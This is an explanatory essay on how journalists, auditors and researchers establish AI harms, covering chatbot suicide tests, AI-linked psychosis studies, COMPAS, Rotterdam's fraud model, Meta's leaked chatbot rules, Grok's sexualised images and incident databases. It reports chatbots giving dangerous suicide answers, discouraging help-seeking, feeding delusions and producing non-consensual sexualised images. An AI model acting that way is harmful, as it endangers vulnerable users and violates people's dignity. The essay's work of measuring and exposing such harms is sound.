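# Sources of Evidence About AI Harms: Journalism, Audits and Researcher Access to Data

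## What does it take to show that an AI system has done harm?

The public learns about harm from AI mainly through journalists, auditors and researchers. Journalists investigate particular cases using documents and interviews. Auditors test a system or examine a company's conduct against a stated question or standard. Researchers study records of real use. They get these records from users, from companies that choose to publish figures or, in the European Union, under a law that lets approved researchers request data from the largest online services. Much of the recent evidence concerns chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, particularly what they write to people in mental distress.

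*AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for ranking AI risks, defines an AI harm as physical, psychological or other consequential damage that people, organisations, society or the environment suffer through the use or misuse of an AI system. An AI incident is the event that causes the harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one of these but has not yet done so.

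If an AI incident is defined as an event in which an AI system "leads to" harm, a literal reading would stop anyone from recording one until somebody had proved what caused the injury, which may take years in court or never happen. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors of that database, a public catalogue that draws mainly on news reports, require only an "alleged harm or near harm". A workable definition of an AI incident is similarly an event in which, according to some report, the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm, even though the report may be wrong about the cause.

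### Five different claims

In an invented case, a woman who has lost her job tells a chatbot that she cannot see a way forward. The chatbot replies that her antidepressants are the real problem, that she should stop taking them at once, and that there is no need to tell her doctor. Eight days later she is in hospital. Someone who hears this story might draw several conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

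- The harm can happen: this chatbot is capable of giving such advice to a person in distress. One documented test is enough.
- It did happen: a real person in distress received the advice. This takes an authentic record of the conversation.
- It happens at a certain rate: some known share of distressed users get advice like this. This takes a count of the bad replies and a count of all the conversations in which they could have occurred.
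- The system caused the injury: the woman would have stayed out of hospital if the chatbot had replied differently. This takes a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.
- A remedy reduced the harm: after the company changed the chatbot, fewer people came to grief, and the change was the reason. This takes a comparison of harm with and without the change, on the same measure.

### Whether it can happen, and whether it did

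Testers can show that a harm is possible without finding a victim. They send a chatbot the woman's message, or one like it, and record the reply. Because replies vary partly by chance, the same message can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next, so careful testers send it many times. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots. They asked each question 100 times on the ordinary consumer website and 100 times through the programming interface that other companies use to build products on the same model, collecting 30,000 replies in total. When asked the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the chatbots answered directly in 4.6% of replies on the consumer sites and 24.8% through the programming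 interface.

These results show that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, and that this happens more easily by one route than the other. But 4.6% is not the share of suicidal users who get such an answer, because the researchers picked the questions, asked each one equally often and started a new conversation every time, whereas real users choose their own words and may write for hours. A test that finds no dangerous answers doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe, either. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every hundred attempts on average, a tester who asks a hundred times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it.

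If the transcript of the woman in the example is genuine and complete, it establishes that the dangerous advice reached a real person in distress, even if no tester can get the chatbot to repeat the reply. The company may have replaced the model in the meantime. Completeness matters because the same words would mean something else if, twenty messages earlier, the user had asked for help with a scene in a novel. Her hospital notes would separately establish the admission. Together, these records would establish the advice and the illness, but not how they are connected or how many other people had the same experience.

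### How often it happens

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or decisions in which a harm occurs. It equals the number of harmful uses divided by the total number of uses, the denominator. The woman's transcript shows one harmful conversation but not the total number of conversations. If the chatbot held a thousand conversations with distressed people that year, one bad reply makes a rate of 0.1%, but if it held ten million, the rate is one in ten million. The number of harmful conversations is also uncertain, because other people may have received the same advice without reporting it.

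The choice of denominator can greatly change a reported rate of harm. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a Tennessee hospital system for patients whose use of a chatbot had, according to their clinicians' notes, worsened a psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). They found 28, which is 0.013% of the 215,712 patients in the search but 38% of the 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained a relevant mention of AI.

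Bergson and colleagues add that their 0.013% converges with the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance means very little, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of individual messages. OpenAI also counted signs of illness whether or not the chatbot had made anything worse. The hospital count depends on clinicians having asked about chatbots and recorded the answer, a weakness Bergson and colleagues acknowledge.

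That weakness is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases one sees differ systematically from the cases one does not. It is clearest in collections of volunteered reports. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group through a form on its website. Clinicians found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of them, or 55%. This figure does not estimate the rate among chatbot users, or even among troubled ones, because people came to the form to report harm. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts, which may only reflect how many people use it. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised their beliefs as doubtful, was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by relatives, partners and friends than in accounts by the affected people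 themselves. All four accounts of a death by suicide were necessarily second-hand. Morrin and colleagues state that their data show neither prevalence nor cause. The accounts are still valuable as evidence of what people have gone through, although nobody verified them.

Companies are much better placed than outsiders to estimate rates because they hold the conversations, but rare events are hard to count even with complete logs. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are in suicidal danger, and an automatic detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 500 of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 2,000 by mistake, so the apparent rate will be more than double the true one. OpenAI warns of this problem with its own estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure also measures distress,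 so calculating the rate of harm would require knowing how many of those users received a dangerous reply.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate both harm and use. They point out that raw incident counts combine how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. To separate the last two, they applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to estimates of weekly American users of all chatbots, then applied the shares of undesired replies that OpenAI had published for successive models. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. The estimated number of relevant conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm per conversation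 fell from roughly 60% to 33% even as the total rose.

The fall in the rate is more believable than the rate itself. OpenAI measured the share of undesired replies in conversations it had selected because they were likely to make the model fail, and it states that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The calculation treats these rates as if they did, so the resulting figures in the millions are probably too high. If the tests exaggerated failure by the same factor in both years, the exaggeration cancels out of the trend. Even so, after allowing for rough uncertainty in each estimate, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of their own reading, that use rose and harm per use fell, at only 59%.

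### What caused it

The chatbot's reply put the woman in hospital only if she would have stayed out without it. Her transcript cannot show what would have happened without the reply. She had already lost her job and was in despair, and she might have stopped her medication anyway. But the reply may also have been the deciding factor.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. OpenAI also relies on the chats in its defence, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described risk factors dating from several years before he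 used it, and that the full chat history shows the chatbot did not cause his death. Both sides accept that the conversations about suicide took place, but they draw opposite conclusions from them. In late 2026, a San Francisco court was still considering the separate question of legal responsibility in the cases covered by KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

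Doctors who examine the patient also have difficulty establishing whether a chatbot caused the harm. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also gone a week without sleep and arrived with a slight fever. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. "Cause" can also mean several things, such as making existing symptoms worse or setting off new ones. Of the 28 patients in the Tennessee records, Bergson and colleagues put 18 in the first group and only three, all previously healthy, in the second. They add that their study design cannot establish causation for any of the patients. *Characterizing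 the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might feed delusions, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused one.

Better evidence would come from following people over time. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had done this for young users. They propose recruiting adolescents at high risk, asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to for support, and matching the answers with their chatbot transcripts. This would show whether a bad conversation came before or after a teenager began to feel worse. Some doubt would remain, because a teenager may write to a chatbot more often when she is getting worse for other reasons. A study of thousands of people could also show that a chatbot raises the risk of hospital admission on average without showing whether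 it did so for a particular person.

### Whether a remedy worked

If the company retrains the chatbot to stop advising people to come off their medication, the easiest thing to check is whether its replies improved. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) took simulated conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a safer one, and had the chatbot generate its next reply again. The new replies were less concerning. Because the researchers changed only one message and held the rest of the conversation fixed, this is good causal evidence about the chatbot's next reply. The study could not measure effects on health, since the conversations were simulated and involved no patients.

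OpenAI reported a measure closer to real use. It estimated that replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm became 65% rarer after an update in 2025. It did not publish the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot tell whether hundreds or hundreds of thousands of failures remain. The company also wrote the standards, and it cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Even a perfect score would not show what happened to the people in those conversations. Many tests give a chatbot credit for supplying a crisis line number, but Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

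### Who holds the evidence

The company holds the logs, which supply the denominator, along with its internal test results and the dates when it changed the model. It generally does not know what happened to users afterwards. In the invented case, it could see that the woman stopped writing, but not that she was in hospital. The hospital has a record of the illness but, at best, only a line in the notes about a chatbot. This split in the evidence is a large part of why cause is so hard to establish, and it is why Bergson and colleagues call for studies that include chat logs.

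A user has one chat history, often a long one. The parents in Aquilina's report found thousands of messages on their daughter's phone, and Zuromski and colleagues note that users can download their transcripts and give them to researchers. A tester has the system's answers to chosen prompts, as many as time and money allow, but usually no data about real users. Such testing is one kind of audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a set standard. A company's own staff or outsiders can carry out an audit, and outsiders' access ranges from the model's replies alone to its inner workings.

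Journalists get their evidence from documents and witnesses. In the Raine case, the first report, by Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, drew on the parents' legal complaint, which quotes from the chats. According to The Decoder, OpenAI objects that the family selected the excerpts, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can read only the passages the family chose. Still, a reporter who wins a family's trust can sometimes compare the chat history, the medical record and the relatives' account, which neither the company nor the hospital is in a position to do. Reporters can only do this for one case at a time.

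## How do journalists establish that an AI system has failed?

Reporters have no legal power to make a company open its systems, so they request records from public bodies, persuade insiders to pass on documents, test products as any customer could, or collect what a system has already posted publicly. The method largely determines whether they can report a failure rate or only an example.

### Public records: the COMPAS risk score

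COMPAS is a commercial scoring system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so in 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the procedure. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores when deciding whom to hold in jail before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The reporters requested and received scores from the sheriff's office for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website, and matched the scores to the records by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found incorrect matches in 3.75%.

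Northpointe's guide describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. The reporters therefore counted new arrests over two years for the 7,214 people they could follow that long, and treated a "medium" or "high" score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black people had a medium or high score, against 23% of white people. The opposite error favoured white defendants, as 48% of those arrested again had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants arrested again.

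Northpointe disputed the analysis, denying in ProPublica's main article, *Machine Bias*, that the results "accurately reflect the outcomes from the application of the model". It gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. In a technical reply that July, Northpointe argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. ProPublica had counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, whereas Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people reoffended. Northpointe's measure is closer to what a judge with a score wants to know. By that measure the results were nearly equal across races, which is also true in ProPublica's own counts.

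| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Medium or high score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
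| The same share if the two rows above it were equal for both races | 42% | 26% |

Later in 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. If two groups reoffend at different rates and an imperfect score's flags are equally reliable for both, the score must produce false positives or false negatives at different rates in the two groups.

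The proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends, the score flags a share t of those reoffenders, and a share v of all the people it flags goes on to reoffend. For every correct flag there are then (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If two groups have the same v and t, the group with the larger p must have the larger false positive rate. The rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the score's flags are never wrong. The last row of the table applies the formula to Broward County, using the combined values for all defendants for both races. These are 61% for v (63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants) and 63% for t. Even with v and t equal, the score would wrongly flag 42% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of white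 defendants who did not. This difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap that ProPublica found.

The unequal error rates are real, but they do not by themselves prove that Northpointe built a score that treats equally risky people differently by race. Whether they are unfair depends on whom one thinks a score should protect, which is not a mathematical question. The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica counted arrests, which depend on whom the police watch as well as on who commits crimes.

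*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. This mistake left too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. It barely changed the two error rates that made the headlines. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, which few newsrooms did for an investigation of this size.

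ProPublica could calculate error rates because the county released every score, including the correct ones. But its study compared scores with later arrests, not with judges' decisions, so it does not show how many people spent longer in jail because of a wrong score.

### Obtaining the model: Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

ProPublica had the scores but not the model that produced them, so it could only infer what drove them. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained a machine-learning model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had built with the consultancy Accenture. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly searched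 through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that Rotterdam gave the most access of dozens of cities, and that getting it took nearly two years. The city first sent the source code, a list of the model's 315 inputs and the city's own evaluations of the model's performance. Itispatched the trained model only after months of sometimes contentious negotiation.

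Rotterdam refused to release the model's training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts summarising each variable. The reporters found individual people's records, without names or phone numbers, in the code of the file that held the charts. The city had disclosed the records by accident and later asked the reporters to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication.

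With the model and the data, the journalists could run controlled experiments. They made two copies of the dataset, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Everything else about each person stayed the same, so any difference came from the recorded gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Repeating the test with a set of language variables showed that poor Dutch made a person 2.22 times as likely to be placed in that group as good Dutch.

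The experiment also showed that having children mattered less than it first appeared. In the real data, parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share. Combinations of traits had much larger effects. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be classed as high-risk as a profile of a single Dutch man.

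This is strong evidence about what changed the score, but Braun and colleagues could not tell whether the people whose scores were raised had broken the rules more often. Rotterdam withheld the outcome of each past investigation, and without those outcomes nobody can calculate the kind of error rates that ProPublica calculated for COMPAS. The data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had a recorded infringement, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, even though age was the model's most important input.

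In its internal evaluation, the city found that the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. By a rough calculation, if random checks find an infringement 21% of the time, checks on people the model flagged would find one about 32% of the time, so roughly two in three of those people would have done nothing wrong. That share may matter more to a welfare recipient than any of the comparisons between groups.

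Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions through its own tests. It had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up on the model. WIRED reports that the city paused the system in 2021 after government-backed auditors criticised it, well before the investigation was published. The reporters therefore explained a failure that officials already knew about. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, retold the case less precisely, writing that Rotterdam used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. That is about how many people the city scored. It investigated far fewer, and not all of those lost money.

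### Leaked documents: Meta's rules for chatbots

Records laws cover public bodies, so reporters usually need a leak to get a private company's internal papers. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters text, describes rules that let a chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The rules also set limits, such as a ban on describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and a required disclaimer on some false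 content.

Reuters took the document to Meta, which confirmed that it was authentic. After receiving Reuters' questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in the document that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Stone also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had raised and declined to share the revised version.

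The document is excellent evidence of what Meta permitted but much weaker evidence of what its chatbots did, because a rule that allows a reply does not show that any child received one, let alone how many did. The standards also include a warning that they do not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" output. However, The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. That reporting showed the behaviour, and the leaked document made it much harder to dismiss as a malfunction.

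Leaks occasionally supply rates as well. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces later articles based on other Meta documents. In those documents, the company estimated that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. Only Meta could calculate or check that figure. Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but it declined to provide a better figure.

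Reporting can also uncover a company's tests of its competitors. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports WIRED's finding that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI handled the topics of suicide, drugs and sex. Newsrooms run similar tests themselves, but few could afford to do so at this scale.

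### Freedom of information: a minister's ChatGPT logs

Normally only the user and the company have chat logs, but when the user is a public official, journalists may be able to obtain them under freedom of information law. In January 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker, writing for New Scientist, asked the British government for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's later reply, *Copy of an FOI response about Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), links the request to Stokel-Walker's article.

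The department refused at first. *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) includes its reasons: the account mixed personal and official conversations, the law covered only the official ones, and separating them in the form requested would cost more than the £600 limit, equivalent to 24 hours of work. In the refusal, the department said it could answer within the limit if the request covered only a plain text copy of Kyle's official prompts and the replies. A request in those words was submitted the same day, and the logs were released a month later.

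In *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), the minister asks which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses are slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion means, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics to a layperson. ChatGPT answers the business question with ten reasons, including a lack of government support. The exchange shows that a minister put a policy question to a chatbot and received a particular answer, but it doesn't document a harm. To establish that the answer affected policy, a reporter would need further records from around the same time, such as drafts or advice to the minister, and the published text has no dates to match them with.

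Journalists can obtain AI chat logs through freedom of information requests only if the logs have been kept. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, says that prompts and replies fall under the law when staff at a public authority use AI for work, and that the authority must search the tool if it stores past conversations. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) describes New Scientist's requests about Redbox, a chatbot built for civil servants. Thousands of officials were using it, but departments said they kept no record of what those officials had typed.

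The agency also decides which conversations count as official, and the requester sees only the result. Records requests are therefore better suited to studying how governments use AI than how AI affects members of the public, whose conversations appear, if at all, through lawsuits or research.

### Tests and counts that a newsroom can run itself

Journalists can establish some failures by testing AI systems themselves, without records or sources. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested whether chatbots would repeat foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the method in detail. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed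 the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots and collected results from four search engines.

NPR then judged each AI reply by three tests: whether it opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it ended with the right conclusion. NPR classed a reply that passed all three as a debunking, one that failed all three as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. Doubt appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

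The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they were less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a falsehood entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the ordinary links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more often than they succeeded. The comparison with search is the best part of the design, because a 25% failure rate is hard to judge unless we know how people would have fared without the chatbot.

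Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use, and that many "failed" replies contained useful context and links. The first objection is right about rates, because the three-quarters score comes from 30 chosen questions, all in English, and does not measure how often users come across propaganda. The comparison between products is still valid, since they were all asked the same questions. However, NPR describes no repeated runs of the kind Cantor and colleagues made, so small differences between products could be due to chance.

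A newsroom can estimate how often an AI system fails when the system's output is public. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find images of women and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

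The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and arrived at 65%, or about three million. It included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The definitions differ enough that the two figures don't contradict each other. Neither method measured consent, so neither total counts victims. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. X and its owner, xAI, did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

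### Which failures reporters find

Grok's images were public, but most chatbot conversations are private, and a reporter who learns about one usually does so because something went badly wrong. On the day Reuters published Meta's rules, it also ran Horwitz's story about a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to travel to meet a chatbot character he believed was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). An uneventful conversation with the same character would not have made the news, so these stories have the same selection bias as a collection of volunteered reports. NPR's largely reassuring result is a useful exception. Its reporters had chosen a question and a set of tests, and they published the answer even though it went against the fears that had prompted the work.

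Access, as well as severity and novelty, affects which AI systems journalists investigate. Lighthouse Reports states that it chose Rotterdam for its centrepiece even though the city's system was not especially novel. Rotterdam stood out because it gave the journalists access. The most forthcoming city therefore got the closest public examination of its failings. Dozens of others kept their models private, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are better or worse than Rotterdam's. Officials who have seen this happen have an obvious reason to refuse the next request for access.

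Sources also have their own interests. The family in a lawsuit wants to win it, and a leaker may want to damage a manager or save a project. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had been in litigation with Elon Musk, X's owner, since 2023. NewsGuard, whose business is tracking falsehoods, chose the stories for NPR's test and wrote the fact-checks used to mark it. Such interests don't make the evidence false. Asking the company to confirm a document, as Reuters did, guards against forgery but does little to prevent a source from picking out the worst pages. The best protection is to obtain everything, as ProPublica did in Broward County, so that no source chooses what journalists see, but they can hardly ever do this with a company's private conversations.

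Defenders of this kind of journalism can reply that many important questions can be answered without knowing how often a system fails. If a company says its chatbots may not flirt with children, one authentic rulebook that allows it is enough to refute the claim. Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can count it, and researchers can learn from a single case what to look for. Researchers across the field of algorithmic fairness went on to use ProPublica's data.

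Good reporting can also force changes, though reporters often enlarge an inquiry that somebody else started. There is strong evidence that Reuters prompted a change, since Meta itself said that it removed the passages after the agency's questions. Senator Edward Markey, who had already written to Mark Zuckerberg in September 2023, cited the Reuters findings in his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*. Meta later restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In other cases, the reporting came later. It followed the auditors' work in Rotterdam and the parents' lawsuit in the Raine case, and several governments had begun to investigate Grok before the New York Times published its count.

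A change a company makes after a news report may be narrower than it looks. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with the company, and Google said it had updated some of its replies. Either step would improve the score on a repeat of the same test, but not necessarily the product's handling of other false stories, so someone has to test it again with new questions.

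Reuters went back to Grok after X said in January 2026 that it would no longer let people use Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothing. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave the chatbot a series of prompts, some of which said that the people pictured had not consented. The chatbot still produced sexualised images at times. The longer version in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, adds that the flood of such images from the public account had subsided. The restrictions had reduced the number of public images, which outsiders could count, but the chatbot was still making images in private that outsiders could not count.

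## What can counts of reported AI incidents tell us?

Incident databases gather thousands of news stories about AI failures, and people often quote their yearly totals as a measure of how dangerous AI has become. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both depend almost entirely on the news, so their totals measure how many stories about harm were published rather than how much harm occurred.

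### From news story to database entry

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, inspired by aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that the law requires American aviation companies to report accidents. No such duty existed for AI, so the database included cases notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. A research assistant started from links that two researchers had collected, searched Google for related cases, and read the promising results on the first three pages.

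Anyone can now submit a news report through a web form. Human editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm, and whether it belongs to an incident already recorded. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors, one of whom described searching for more articles about an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out.

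The OECD has automated the same job. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's software takes the roughly 1,000 groups a day that concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm.

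Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It also checks whether the new event belongs with any of the ten most similar existing entries. The software keeps adding articles to an entry for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up in a separate entry, so a death and a lawsuit over it months later could be counted as two incidents.

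The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026, up from about 16,133 at the end of June, an increase of roughly 22 a day. The AIID is much smaller. Richards and colleagues downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 related news reports from it in March 2025. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of over 1,600 "reports" for the AIID. This is almost certainly the number of incidents, since the AIID already had far more reports than that in March 2025.

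Some of the difference comes from what the OECD includes. Of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, six were hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a crash in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Among the incidents, a breach of Canadian government networks seems to appear twice, and one of those entries combines it with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. It would therefore be wrong to quote the total of 19,533 as a number of cases of harm, even if no cases were missing.

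### What counts as one incident

Human editors also have trouble deciding what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many of the children went into foster care. Editors could record this as one incident or as one for every family. A popular chatbot raises the same problem every day, because a small error rate across millions of users produces thousands of nearly identical failures.

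The AIID responded by creating extra categories. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor (2022) proposed calling a repeat of a known failure a "variant" if it had the same causes, involved the same system and did similar harm. Reports of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone would become "issues", which are close to the OECD's hazards. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes software that can help editors sort new reports by searching the database for related incidents.

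The choice of unit can change a count enormously. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, four separate cases remained. In the AIID they found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that range came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

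### What researchers have learned from the entries

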